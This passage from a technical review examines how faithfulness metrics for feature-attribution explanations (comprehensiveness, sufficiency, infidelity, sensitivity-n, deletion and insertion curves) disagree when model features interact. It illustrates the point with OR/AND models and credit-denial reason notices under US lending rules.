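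In their example, a short credit history and high utilization (use of most of one's available credit) add 4 to the log-odds, but only when they occur together. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, independently. The Shapley values are 2 for history, 2 for utilization, 3 for delinquency and 2.5 for inquiries, so a two-reason notice lists delinquency and inquiries. But correcting either history or utilization would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the utilization figure were a mistake, the applicant would have no reason to check it based on the notice.

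Ranking factors by what each correction would achieve alone can count the same effect twice. History and utilization would both get 4, and the notice would name them both, although correcting one achieves nothing more once the other is corrected. The Shapley value avoids this double counting.

Ranking by single corrections also fails when either factor is enough to trigger the penalty. As in the OR model, neither correction alone changes anything, so neither factor gets credit. If the penalty were 8 points, it would make up more than half of the applicant's 13.5-point difference from the approved profile, and a notice based on single corrections would still omit it.

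Comprehensiveness and sufficiency would pick different pairs again. With a penalty of 4 in both versions, the choices are:

| Rule for choosing two reasons | Penalty needs both factors | Either factor triggers the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Largest Shapley values | Delinquency, inquiries | Delinquency, inquiries |
| Largest single corrections | History, utilization | Delinquency, inquiries |
| Best comprehensiveness | Delinquency and either history or utilization | Delinquency, inquiries |
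| Best sufficiency | Delinquency, inquiries | Delinquency and either history or utilization |

When the penalty needs both factors, correcting delinquency and utilization lowers the score by 7, compared with 5.5 for delinquency and inquiries. A notice listing delinquency and utilization therefore correctly identifies the more useful pair for an applicant who can fix two things. A notice listing delinquency and inquiries is accurate about a different claim, since only that pair would raise an approved applicant's score by as much as 5.5 on its own.

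The reasons in the notice also depend on the choice of approved profile. Suppose the approved applicant also has high utilization. A short history alone then accounts for the whole 4, and the Shapley notice lists history and delinquency. The Wells Fargo procedure allows several profiles, and its published illustration uses favourable values at the 75th percentile of each predictor. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the approval threshold, because the notice should explain why the lender refused the application rather than approved it, and because applicants need to know where they fell short.

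### What the US rules on "principal reasons" settle

The duty to give principal reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the implementing regulation, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and forbids a lender using a scoring system from leaving out any factor that was a principal reason. The lender must give the real reason even if its connection to creditworthiness is obscure, as with the age of the applicant's car.

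The rules don't specify how many reasons a lender must give, although the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help. A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted, so "length of residence" is acceptable even though "too short a period of residence" would be more informative. The rules also don't require a particular method for selecting reasons. The interpretation gives two example methods. Both select the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average, but one uses the average for applicants at or slightly above the passing score, and the other uses the average for all applicants. Any other method that produces substantially similar results is also acceptable.

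Both examples depend on each factor having its own score, as on a scorecard that adds up points, where the correct ranking is not in dispute. When history and utilization jointly cause a penalty, neither has a separate score to compare with an average, and the interpretation gives no method for assigning one. The ban on omitting a principal reason doesn't help much either, since the dispute is over which factors are principal. It does count against ranking factors by correcting one at a time when either factor alone triggers a large penalty, because the penalty remains after each correction and the method would never disclose it.

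The law's purposes support different answers. Congress wanted notices to discourage discrimination by making lenders state the grounds for their decisions, and to help applicants correct errors and improve their applications. Shanklin and colleagues think the second purpose counts against the Shapley ranking in the loan example, but don't propose a replacement. The bureau stated in 2022 that the duty to give accurate reasons applies fully to complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but the statute and the official interpretation still apply, and a 2026 revision of the regulation kept the notice requirements.

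### Whether some metrics are simply unreliable

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of criterion should depend on how the explanation will be used. They consider two other accounts of why metrics disagree: researchers hold rival ideas of faithfulness, or they agree on a target but measure it with different errors. They argue against the measurement-error account by pointing out that the criteria define different quantities. The four-feature example supports them, because its reversals involve no noise or estimation. They argue against the rival-ideas account on the grounds that all eight criteria evaluate explanations using the model's scores on original and altered inputs. This argument is weaker, because their framework admits only criteria of that kind and so excludes the view that explanations should match the model's internal computation.

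Other researchers blame the metrics. In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) trained decision trees on two sets of 52,000 synthetic images of simple shapes. A decision tree reaches its output by testing one pixel after another, so they treated the pixels each tree tested for an image as the perfect explanation and checked whether four metrics gave it a perfect score. None did, and the best missed it by 30%. They concluded that current metrics are not reliable enough for real use.

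The experiment doesn't establish that. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues weighted each pixel by impurity, which measures how mixed the training labels are at a split, not how much a given image's score would change if the pixel changed. Decision trees also contain many interactions. A tree that outputs 1 only if two pixels are both bright is the AND model, and no attribution for that model predicts the effect of every removal. Even a metric that works as designed can therefore give every attribution an imperfect score.

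Similar doubts apply to part of the evidence in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (Barr, Fatsi and colleagues, 2023), which compares PGI with two other measures on five tabular datasets. One is an ablation test, which alters features in ranked order and tracks the model's performance. The other measures how closely an explanation resembles the other candidates. The paper reports "little consensus" among the three, even for logistic regression. But the resemblance measure compares explanations with each other, so it doesn't test a claim about the model. PGI and ablation rank the same three explanations highest, in the same order, on every dataset, and only the resemblance measure gives different lists.

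Barr and colleagues also took the true explanations of a logistic regression, which multiplied each feature's coefficient by its value, and shuffled a growing fraction of them between inputs. Ablation scores worsened steadily, as expected, but PGI scores did not. PGI adds small random noise to features, and in a linear model the effect of that noise on the log-odds depends on the coefficient, not on the feature's value. Shuffling changes the values but not the coefficients, so PGI scores would not be expected to fall much. PGI was probably testing a claim about sensitivity to small changes, which is different from the claim in the explanations.

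Some of their other results are harder to excuse. On a dataset of spam emails, three different baselines for Integrated Gradients ranked first in turn as more features were altered, with the lead changing after 11 features and again after 41. With one type of noise, random numbers also ranked above a genuine explanation. The intended use of an explanation can sometimes determine the number of features to alter, as the length of a credit notice does, but it rarely determines the amount of noise.

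A metric should at least score a real explanation above random numbers. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, measured how often six metrics did this on 8,000 pairs for each of three text datasets and two classifiers. Comprehensiveness scored the real explanation higher about 76% of the time and sufficiency about 74%, where guessing would give 50%. A test of whether removing the top word changes the predicted class did so only about 9% of the time, mostly because removing one word seldom changes the class, so both explanations fail. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Their results are a good reason to drop the top-word test, but not to choose one metric over another when both beat chance and test different claims. On one film review, sufficiency ranked the popular method LIME last of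 four, while a metric that counts how many words must be removed before the class changes ranked it first.

Inconsistency across inputs is another warning sign. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) reports that metrics for image heatmaps rank the same methods differently from one image to the next, so rankings on some images don't reliably predict rankings on new ones. Because the metric is the same for every image, these differences can't come from testing different claims. They could come from noise in the metric, or from real differences in faithfulness, since a method can be faithful on one image and not on another.

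The newest comparison, *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026), is more encouraging. It evaluated 13 explanation methods on models that process forms, receipts and other documents. Across eight datasets, three metrics from different families (AOPC, faithfulness correlation and sufficiency) ranked the methods similarly. Monotonicity, which checks whether the score rises steadily as features are restored in order of importance, did not correlate with any other metric, and neither did a noise-based version of infidelity. Saifullah and colleagues call both unreliable. Neither could separate the explanation methods statistically, so they are of little use for testing any claim, even if they correlate poorly with other metrics because they test something distinct.

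The criteria can agree over whole datasets even though they reverse in the four-feature model. A method can do best on average under every criterion and still produce an explanation on which the criteria conflict. The choice of claim may make little difference to someone choosing a method for general use, but it can matter to a refused applicant, who receives an explanation of one decision.

Sarpong and Commey advise testers to use several metrics and report where they disagree. This is sensible as long as testers don't average the results, because the average of a dependence test and a sufficiency test measures neither claim. The advice also leaves the tester to decide which result matters.

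Once the claim to be tested is chosen, a separate explanation method may be unnecessary. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, point out that every metric defines its own best explanation, which can often be computed or found by search. Occlusion, which scores each word by how much the model's output falls when only that word is removed, is by construction the best explanation for any metric that compares scores with single removals. On a sentiment classifier, however, it reached a comprehensiveness of only 0.51, compared with 0.68 for LIME and 0.74 for an explanation they found by searching for high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency together. The searched explanation also had the best sufficiency, so the claims these two metrics test need not conflict much in practice. A lender that wants its notices to name the largest single corrections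 can likewise calculate those corrections directly, and testing the notices by the same measure afterwards would only check the arithmetic.

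## Tests that compare attributions with measured changes

Occlusion passes any test that removes one feature at a time, but tests that remove several at once are harder. An attribution has no number for a group of features, so the tester adds up its members' numbers and compares the total with the measured fall in the score. This comparison is only guaranteed to work if the features contribute independently, so these tests depend on additivity more directly than the others do.

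Write D(S) for the fall in the score when the tester removes the features in S and keeps the rest. With two features,

D(12) = D(1) + D(2) − interaction

The separate falls therefore add up to more than the joint one in the AND model, and to less in the OR model.

### Sensitivity-n, faithfulness correlation and infidelity

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced a property called sensitivity-n. An attribution φ satisfies it at an input if, for every set S of exactly n features,

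(the sum of φᵢ over the features i in S) = D(S)

Sensitivity-1 requires each feature's attribution to equal the drop in the model's score when that feature alone is removed, so occlusion always satisfies it. When n is the total number of features, sensitivity-n requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the input's score and the baseline's. This property is called completeness, and Shapley values always satisfy it.

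Since the property either holds or fails, Ancona and colleagues also measured how close a method comes to satisfying it. They drew 100 random sets of n features from an input, set each set's features to zero, and recorded the sum of their attributions and the fall in the score. They then computed the Pearson correlation between the two. They repeated this for values of n from 1 to about 80% of the features, and averaged the correlation for each n over about 1,000 inputs.

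Faithfulness correlation is the same calculation at a single value of n, with a baseline of the tester's choice. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define it as

faithfulness correlation = corr(the sum of φᵢ over i in S, D(S)), over sets S of size n

They note that a random sample of sets may give an inaccurate estimate. With 20 features there are already 15,504 sets of five.

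Infidelity replaces the correlation with a squared error. For removals, it is

infidelity = the average of [(the sum of φᵢ over i in S) − D(S)]² over the sets S drawn

The tester chooses how often to draw each set of features, removes each set drawn, and averages the squared gap between the predicted and measured falls in the model's output. A lower average is better. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, preferred this measure to the correlation partly because it is easier to optimise. They also wanted to allow other changes to the input, such as moving it towards a baseline with random noise added.

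Their general formula is a trap for anyone who applies it to Shapley values. For a change I, which the tester subtracts from the input x of a model f, it reads

infidelity = the average of (I·φ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

where I·φ multiplies each attribution by the amount its feature changes and adds up the results. This suits attributions that give an effect per unit of change, as gradients do. Shapley values and occlusion already give the effect of the whole change. An example from Ancona and colleagues shows the difference. A model predicts future capital as 1.05 times a first investment of $100,000 plus 10 times a second investment of $1,000. The effects per dollar are 1.05 and 10, while the contributions are $105,000 and $10,000, so even the ranking reverses. If a tester puts the contribution of $105,000 into the general formula, it predicts that removing the first investment will cost $10.5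 billion. The model is additive and the attribution is correct, but the infidelity is enormous. The tester can avoid this by dividing each contribution by the feature's distance from the baseline, or by using the version for removals above.

### Why no attribution can match every removal

No attribution for the OR model can satisfy both sensitivity-1 and sensitivity-2. Removing either feature alone does not change the score, so sensitivity-1 requires φ₁ = 0 and φ₂ = 0. Removing both lowers the score by 1, so sensitivity-2 requires φ₁ + φ₂ = 1.

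The same conflict arises in any model with an interaction. If an attribution satisfied sensitivity-n for every n, its sums would give every D(S). The score with only the features in S present would then be

v(S) = v(all features) − (the sum of φᵢ over the features i not in S)

This is the equation for an additive model, so a single nonzero interaction of any size rules out such an attribution.

Ancona and colleagues state their version of this result for linear models. They claim in the proof that any nonlinear model has a pair of features whose joint removal lowers the score by a different amount than the sum of their separate removals. That isn't quite right, because nonlinear additive models, such as x₁² + x₂², have no such pair. An OR of three features has no such pair either, although its features do interact. Its score stays at 1 unless all three are removed. The attribution (0, 0,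 0) therefore passes every test on single features and pairs, so a tester who stops at pairs will miss a fact that appears three times in the input.

Sometimes no set of attributions can satisfy sensitivity-n for even a single value of n. In the four-feature model that Shanklin and colleagues use to show that metrics conflict, removing features 1 and 2 lowers the score by 14 and removing 3 and 4 lowers it by 19, so under sensitivity-2 the four attributions must add up to 33. But removing 1 and 4 lowers the score by 13 and removing 2 and 3 lowers it by 15, so the same four attributions must also add up to 28.

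### The lowest infidelity a model allows

If no attribution can predict every fall, the best infidelity may be well above zero. Suppose the tester removes {1}, {2} and {1,2} equally often. For the OR model, the infidelity of an attribution (φ₁, φ₂) is

⅓ [φ₁² + φ₂² + (φ₁ + φ₂ − 1)²]

Setting the two derivatives to zero gives 2φ₁ + φ₂ = 1 and φ₁ + 2φ₂ = 1, so the best attribution is (1/3, 1/3). It predicts falls of 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3, while the actual falls are 0, 0 and 1. Each prediction is off by 1/3, so the infidelity is 1/9.

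For the AND model, where every fall is 1, the expression is

⅓ [(φ₁ − 1)² + (φ₂ − 1)² + (φ₁ + φ₂ − 1)²]

and the best attribution is (2/3, 2/3). Its predictions are also off by 1/3 each, so the lowest infidelity is again 1/9. Other attributions do worse:

| Attribution | Infidelity on OR | Infidelity on AND |
|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3) | 1/9 | 1/3 |
| (2/3, 2/3) | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| (1/2, 1/2), the Shapley values of both | 1/6 | 1/6 |
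| (0, 0), occlusion for OR | 1/3 | 1 |
| (1, 1), occlusion for AND | 1 | 1/3 |
| (1, 0) | 1/3 | 1/3 |

With these removals, the lowest infidelity that any attribution can reach for a two-feature model with interaction c is c²/9. The best attribution spreads the mismatch evenly, with an error of size |c|/3 on each of the three removals. Shapley values predict the joint removal exactly but are off by |c|/2 on each single removal, which gives c²/6. Occlusion predicts both single removals exactly but is off by |c| on the joint removal, which gives c²/3. For XOR, where c = −2, the infidelity is 4/9 for the best attribution, 2/3 for Shapley values and 4/3 for occlusion.

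No attribution can score below 1/9, so two-thirds of the Shapley values' score of 1/6 is due to the model. The remaining 1/18 isn't clearly a fault, because the attributions that score 1/9 violate completeness. They add up to 2/3 for OR and 4/3 for AND, rather than 1.

Infidelity still distinguishes some explanations that comprehensiveness and sufficiency could not. On either gate, the lopsided attribution (1, 0) scores worse than the Shapley values. But on OR, (1, 0) ties with occlusion, which correctly gives the effect of removing each input alone, so we can't tell from the score what kind of error an explanation contains.

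When a tester compares explanations of one output using the same removals, the lowest achievable infidelity is the same for all of them, so the ranking remains meaningful. That minimum can differ between inputs, so an infidelity of 1/6 on one input and 0 on another doesn't show that the second explanation is better. Edin and colleagues describe a similar problem for AOPC. Infidelity also depends on the units of the score. Doubling the score quadruples the infidelity, so no fixed threshold can separate good explanations from bad ones.

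The minimum infidelity is easy to calculate with Yeh and colleagues' formula for the best attribution, which for removals amounts to an ordinary least-squares regression. For each removal, the tester records a 1 for every removed feature and a 0 for every other feature, then fits the measured falls to these columns without an intercept. The coefficients are the best attribution for those removals, and the average squared residual is the minimum infidelity. The regression needs many more distinct removals than features. Otherwise it can fit the falls exactly, and the minimum will appear to be zero for any model. If the removals cover every subset of features, the average squared residual measures how far the model is from additive.

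### How the choice of removals changes the best attribution

Yeh and colleagues show that several well-known methods minimise infidelity, each for a different choice of removals:

| Removals | Best attribution | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature at a time | Occlusion | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| {1}, {2} and {1,2} equally often | Least-squares fit | (1/3, 1/3) | (2/3, 2/3) |
| All features together | Any attribution that is complete | Any pair adding up to 1 | Any pair adding up to 1 |
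| Sets drawn with Shapley weights | Shapley values | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |

The Shapley weights, used in the loan example, favour very small and very large sets. Their formula divides by zero for the set of all features, which in effect forces the attributions to add up to the total difference. If the tester instead makes tiny changes to one feature at a time, the best attribution approaches the gradient.

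The lowest achievable infidelity also depends on how often each set of features is removed. Suppose the tester removes both features with probability q and otherwise picks one of the two at random. For both gates, the minimum is then q(1 − q)/(1 + 3q). The interaction has its largest effect when q is 1/3, where the three sets are removed equally often and the minimum is 1/9. At q = 0 or q = 1 the minimum is zero, although the model still has the same interaction. Unless the removals were varied enough to reveal an interaction, then, an infidelity of zero does not show that the model is additive.

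For images, the results depend on which pixels are removed together. Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey squares of different sizes and found that the resulting attributions focused on the main subject only when the squares were large. Yeh and colleagues argue that removing scattered pixels may not be meaningful, because the surrounding pixels preserve nearly all the information, so they propose removing random square patches instead.

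As with the choice of metric, the tester should choose removals that suit how the explanation will be used, before looking at any scores. A comparison that uses Shapley weights will favour Shapley values, so their better score is not evidence that they explain the model better.

### When correlation fails

A correlation is defined only if both lists of numbers vary. In the OR and AND models, the two single removals cause equal falls, so faithfulness correlation at n = 1 is undefined for every attribution. It is also undefined at n = 2, because there is only one set to remove. For a product of many features with a baseline of zero, every removal causes the same fall, so the correlation is undefined at any n.

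The correlation is also undefined when all the attributions are equal, even if the falls vary. In their loan example, Shanklin and colleagues assign a score of zero when all the falls are equal, so the notices stay tied. A reader who sees only the zero could mistake it for evidence that the explanation is unrelated to the model. Testers should report how often the correlation was undefined, because leaving those inputs out without saying so would remove some of the clearest cases of interaction.

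With only two sets, the correlation is always 1 or −1 if it is defined. For "not bad", the attributions are 0.3 and 0, and removing each word alone lowers the score by 0.7 and 0.4, so the correlation is 1 despite the interaction of 0.8. Attributions of 0.001 and 0 would also give a correlation of 1.

Larger inputs don't solve this completely, because correlation doesn't depend on the overall size of the attributions or on any constant added to all of them. Consider a model in which three features contribute 1, 2 and 3 points, with a bonus of 10 points if all three are present. Removing one feature lowers the score by 11, 12 or 13, and removing two lowers it by 13, 14 or 15. For sets of either size, the attribution (1, 2, 3) has a correlation of 1 with the drops in score, but it underestimates each drop by 10, so its infidelity is 100.

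Mixing sets of different sizes can also inflate the correlation, because larger sets tend to have both larger attribution sums and larger falls in output. On the OR model, the Shapley values sum to 0.5 for each single feature and 1 for the pair, while the measured falls are 0, 0 and 1. The correlation is exactly 1, although no attribution can bring the infidelity below 1/9. Ancona and colleagues and Bhatt and colleagues both keep the set size fixed, which avoids this problem.

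### The original experiments

Ancona and colleagues devised sensitivity-n to explain a disagreement between two heatmaps of a handwritten zero. Integrated Gradients highlighted the empty space inside the digit, and occlusion did not. When they removed pixels in order of importance, occlusion's ranking lowered the score faster at first, but after about 20 pixels Integrated Gradients' ranking had lowered it further. The explanation they suggested involves the same kind of redundancy as the OR model. Many pixels in the empty centre may carry the same evidence, so removing one has little effect but removing several together has a larger one.

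They then compared five methods: occlusion, Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, the gradient multiplied by the input, and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation at the baseline. The models were two kinds of digit classifier with four activation functions each, a small colour-image classifier, the larger image classifier Inception V3, and two film-review classifiers.

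Occlusion matched single removals by definition, but its correlation with the measured changes fell steadily in all the experiments as n, the number of features removed, grew. The paper recommended occlusion for finding the few most important features, and Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT or relevance propagation for the joint effects of many. DeepLIFT's results were close to those of Integrated Gradients except in models that multiply internal signals together. Relevance propagation failed with two of the activation functions. On Inception V3, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting whether a feature raised or lowered the score.

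The most useful comparison is between the two review classifiers. On the shallow network, all five methods agreed and had close to the maximum correlation for almost every n. Ancona and colleagues concluded that each word contributed almost independently of its context. On the LSTM, a network that reads words in order and uses multiplication to control what it remembers, DeepLIFT diverged from Integrated Gradients. Both classifiers had an accuracy of 87.3%, so comparing their accuracy would not have revealed this difference.

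High correlations alone wouldn't establish that the shallow network was additive, as the bonus example shows, but the agreement between methods supports that conclusion. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) later proved a limit on how far such methods can diverge. It considers methods that are complete, satisfy the linearity axiom and give zero to features that never affect the output. If the model is smooth and similar models get similar attributions, the attributions differ from the gradient times the distance from the baseline by at most an amount proportional to the model's greatest curvature. A linear model has no curvature, so all these methods agree on it. Inferring interactions from disagreement is less safe, because a U-shaped response to one feature is also curvature, so methods can disagree about a model that has no interactions.

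These networks are tiny by current standards, so the correlations say little about how additive a modern language model is.

### What the impossibility theorem for attributions covers

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove a result about someone who sees only an attribution and has to decide between two hypotheses about how the model responds when a feature changes within some neighbourhood of the input. For example, they might have to decide whether a small increase in the feature would raise or lower the score. This result is easy to mistake for the sensitivity-n proof.

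The theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, the common implementation of Shapley values. Linearity here is the axiom about adding models together, under which a method explains each term of an additive model separately. The theorem also requires that the baseline not lie entirely within the neighbourhood, and that the class of possible models be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with compensating behaviour further away. Neural networks easily satisfy this last condition.

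Under these conditions, no decision rule based on the attribution can beat a coin toss in the worst case. For any such rule, the probability of detecting a behaviour when the model has it, plus the probability of ruling it out when the model doesn't, is at most 1 when each is taken for the worst case in the class, and a coin toss already achieves that total.

In one additive model, feature 1 contributes x₁ to the score. In another, it contributes 2x₁ up to x₁ = 2/3 and 2 − x₁ after that. With an input of x₁ = 1 and a baseline of 0, the feature contributes 1 point in both models, and a complete and linear method such as Integrated Gradients gives it an attribution of 1 in both. But a small increase in x₁ raises the first model's score and lowers the second's.

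The theorem doesn't depend on interactions, since neither model contains one. The attribution of 1 correctly predicts the effect of setting the feature to its baseline. Together with the correct attributions for the other features, it satisfies sensitivity-n for every n and has an infidelity of zero. The theorem therefore doesn't explain bad scores on these tests, but it limits what someone can conclude from a good score, because attributions can predict removals perfectly without giving any information about small changes.

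The theorem requires richness in how a model responds to a single feature. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) contrasts this with its own impossibility result, which applies to very simple functions with one group of correlated features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

The theorem covers the worst case, so it doesn't show that attributions are useless for the models people actually train. It also doesn't cover gradients, which are not complete in general and do describe the effects of very small changes. A tester who cares about those effects can calculate infidelity with small changes instead of removals. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct method: define the question precisely, then run the model repeatedly on altered inputs to answer it.

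## Tests that remove features in ranked order

When features interact, no attribution can predict the effect of every removal. A less demanding test ignores the attribution's values and uses only the order in which they rank the features. It removes features starting from the top of the ranking, or adds them to an empty input in the same order, and measures how quickly the model's score changes. An attribution can pass even if its values are wrong. But interactions affect the score at each step, so they can still determine which ranking does best.

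### The procedures

DeYoung and colleagues define comprehensiveness and sufficiency for a set R of features that an explanation names. In the v(S) notation,

comprehensiveness = v(all features) − v(all features except R)

sufficiency = v(all features) − v(R)

The score here is the probability of the class that the model predicted for the full input.

If an explanation gives every word a score, R consists of the k highest-scoring words, where k is the average length of the passages that human annotators marked in that dataset. Since any single cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, DeYoung and colleagues also use the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words and average the results. They chose percentages because the average input is 16 tokens in one of their datasets and 4,761 in another.

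Random rankings provide a baseline for both metrics. On film reviews, LIME, which fits a linear model to the scores of altered copies of the input, beat random rankings on comprehensiveness (0.187 to 0.058) and on sufficiency (0.093 to 0.330), where lower is better. A method can also beat random rankings on one metric but not the other. On a dataset where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, ranking words by the model's attention weights did better than random on comprehensiveness (0.105 to 0.081) but worse on sufficiency (0.583 to 0.487).

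AOPC averages the fall in the score over a whole series of removals. Samek and colleagues define it for a heatmap that ranks L regions of an image:

AOPC = the average, over k = 0, 1, …, L, of [v(all regions) − v(all regions except the top k)]

They then average over the images in the dataset. Because they replace regions with random pixels, they repeat each test ten times. DeYoung and colleagues also use the name AOPC for their five-cutoff averages, while Zhou and Shah average over every possible number of words. Papers that report the same metric may therefore have averaged over different removals.

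*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the deletion and insertion curves now common for images. For deletion, the tester sets the top-ranked pixels to zero a few at a time and plots the probability of the predicted class against the fraction of pixels removed. A smaller area under the curve indicates a better ranking. For insertion, the tester starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the real pixels in ranked order, so a larger area is better.

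Petsiuk and colleagues used blurring for insertion to reduce the chance that pixels restored to a plain background would form a misleading shape, such as an oval that the classifier takes for a balloon. They didn't use it for deletion because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. With these choices, their explanation method scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion for ResNet50, a standard image classifier, compared with 0.122 and 0.694 for LIME.

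The choice of stand-in can produce far larger differences than these. In *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) tested one heatmap of an albatross photograph with several stand-ins. With the same ranking and classifier, the deletion area was 0.27 with black pixels, 0.37 with white, 0.66 with the mean colour and 0.98 with blurring.

### One ranking for every cutoff

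Zhou and Shah prove that comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend only on how the features are ranked. In an additive model, ranking features by how much each adds to the output is best at every cutoff on both metrics. For insertion, *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* proves a result under a weaker condition than additivity. If a single ordering is best at every cutoff, the ranking with the largest area under the insertion curve gives the best set of every size.

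Redundancy can break even the weaker condition. Suppose the score is 0.6 × (a OR b) + 0.4c, all three features are present, and the baseline is zero. The falls depend on the order of removal:

| Order of removal | One removed | Two removed | Three removed | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c, a, b | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.60 |
| a, b, c | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.53 |
| a, c, b | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.47 |

The most damaging single feature to remove is c, but the most damaging pair is a and b. An explanation that names a and b therefore scores higher on comprehensiveness with a cutoff of two, while one that puts c first scores higher on AOPC. (The averages here exclude the starting point, where nothing has been removed, but including it would not change the order.) The largest falls at each cutoff average 0.67, but no ranking can achieve all of them. Someone who needs the most important pair should compare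 pairs directly, because the top two features of a good ranking may not be that pair.

When only one feature is kept, the score is 0.6 for a or b and 0.4 for c. Sufficiency with a cutoff of one therefore favours a or b, whereas AOPC favours c.

The two-feature formula for the sum of comprehensiveness and sufficiency extends to any set R:

comprehensiveness + sufficiency = [v(all features) − v(none)] + interactions between R and the rest

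The last term adds up every interaction that has at least one member inside R and at least one outside. Since it is zero in an additive model, differences in the sum between explanations of the same outputs reveal interactions, even in published results. For Zhou and Shah's sentiment classifier, the averages were:

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.430 |
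| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.435 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.549 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.569 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.646 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.715 |
| Ranking found by search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.760 |

All the explanations covered the same sentences, so an additive classifier would have given the same sum of comprehensiveness and sufficiency in every row. The sums actually range from 0.43 to 0.76. Compared with a random ranking, the searched ranking improved comprehensiveness by 0.52 but sufficiency by only 0.19. The 0.33 gap between these improvements is the difference between the two rankings in how the removed words interact with the kept ones.

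### When an interaction enters the curve

Hama and colleagues worked out exactly how interactions affect the area under an insertion curve. Suppose the tester restores n features in ranked order and adds up the n + 1 scores along the way, including the one at the baseline. Each score is v(none) plus the separate effects of the features restored so far and the interactions among them. An interaction appears only when its last member has been restored. If that member is in position p, the interaction counts towards the scores at positions p, p + 1 and so on up to n, which is n − p + 1 scores. Therefore

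insertion area = the sum, over all sets u of features, of (n − last(u) + 1) × I(u)

Here last(u) is the position of the last member of u, and I(u) is the interaction of u. For a single feature, I(u) is its separate effect. The empty set has position 0 and contributes v(none) to all n + 1 scores. Measuring the area under straight lines between the points would change the total by the same amount for every ranking.

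Under this formula, a high-scoring ranking should put large separate effects early, complete the positive interactions early, and leave at least one member of each negative interaction until late. These aims can conflict with each other and with the Shapley values, which divide each interaction equally among its members regardless of when it appears.

Hama and colleagues give an example with three features. Their separate effects are 3, 2 and 1, features 1 and 2 have an interaction of A, and there are no other interactions. The Shapley values are 3 + A/2, 2 + A/2 and 1. If A is −1.5, they are 2.25, 1.25 and 1, so the Shapley ranking is 1, 2, 3. Its insertion area is

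3 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 + 2 × (−1.5) = 11

Swapping features 2 and 3 delays the negative interaction by one step:

3 × 3 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 1 × (−1.5) = 11.5

Once feature 1 is in place, feature 2 adds only 0.5 and feature 3 adds 1, so restoring feature 3 next raises the curve faster. Feature 2 has the higher Shapley value because the value also counts the orders in which feature 2 goes in before feature 1 and adds 2. The Shapley ranking gives the lower insertion curve whenever A is between −2 and −1. Hama and colleagues don't conclude that either measure is wrong, since the Shapley value averages over many subsets of features and the insertion curve passes through only a few.

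Deletion favours the Shapley ranking in the same example. When the tester removes features from the top, an interaction disappears as soon as its first member goes, so the multiplier becomes the position of that first member:

| Ranking | Scores during insertion | Insertion area (higher is better) | Scores during deletion | Deletion area (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0, 3, 3.5, 4.5 | 11 | 4.5, 3, 1, 0 | 8.5 |
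| 1, 3, 2 | 0, 3, 4, 4.5 | 11.5 | 4.5, 3, 2, 0 | 9.5 |

The two tests can't conflict like this in an additive model with a single baseline, where the two areas add up to a fixed total. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves a similar result for linear models: the explanation methods that are optimal for deletion are also optimal for insertion. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* treats the two curves as equivalent for any model, provided both use the same stand-in for removed features. Its deletion formula removes the lowest-ranked features first, which traces the insertion curve backwards, so the equivalence doesn't extend to the usual deletion test, which removes the highest-ranked features first.

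The albatross results suggest how large the discrepancy can be. If the model were additive, the average heights of the two curves would add up to the full image's score plus the baseline's score. The classifier was confident about the full photograph, so the total should have been near 1 or higher, but with black pixels it was only 0.27 + 0.20 = 0.47. Removing a few pixels lowered the score a lot and restoring a few raised it only a little, as in an AND model, although both curves may also have been lower because half-black images look strange to the classifier.

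### Why Shapley rankings can miss the best order

*TreeGrad-Ranker* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) relates the two tests to a single task, finding a set of features such that the score is high when only those features are present and low when only the others are. It proves that choosing the top k features by Shapley value solves this task exactly, not for the original model but for the additive model that best fits all the values of v(S) under a particular weighting. The quality of the ranking therefore depends on how well the additive model fits, so a test that uses Shapley values to rank features relies on additivity even though it seems to need only an order.

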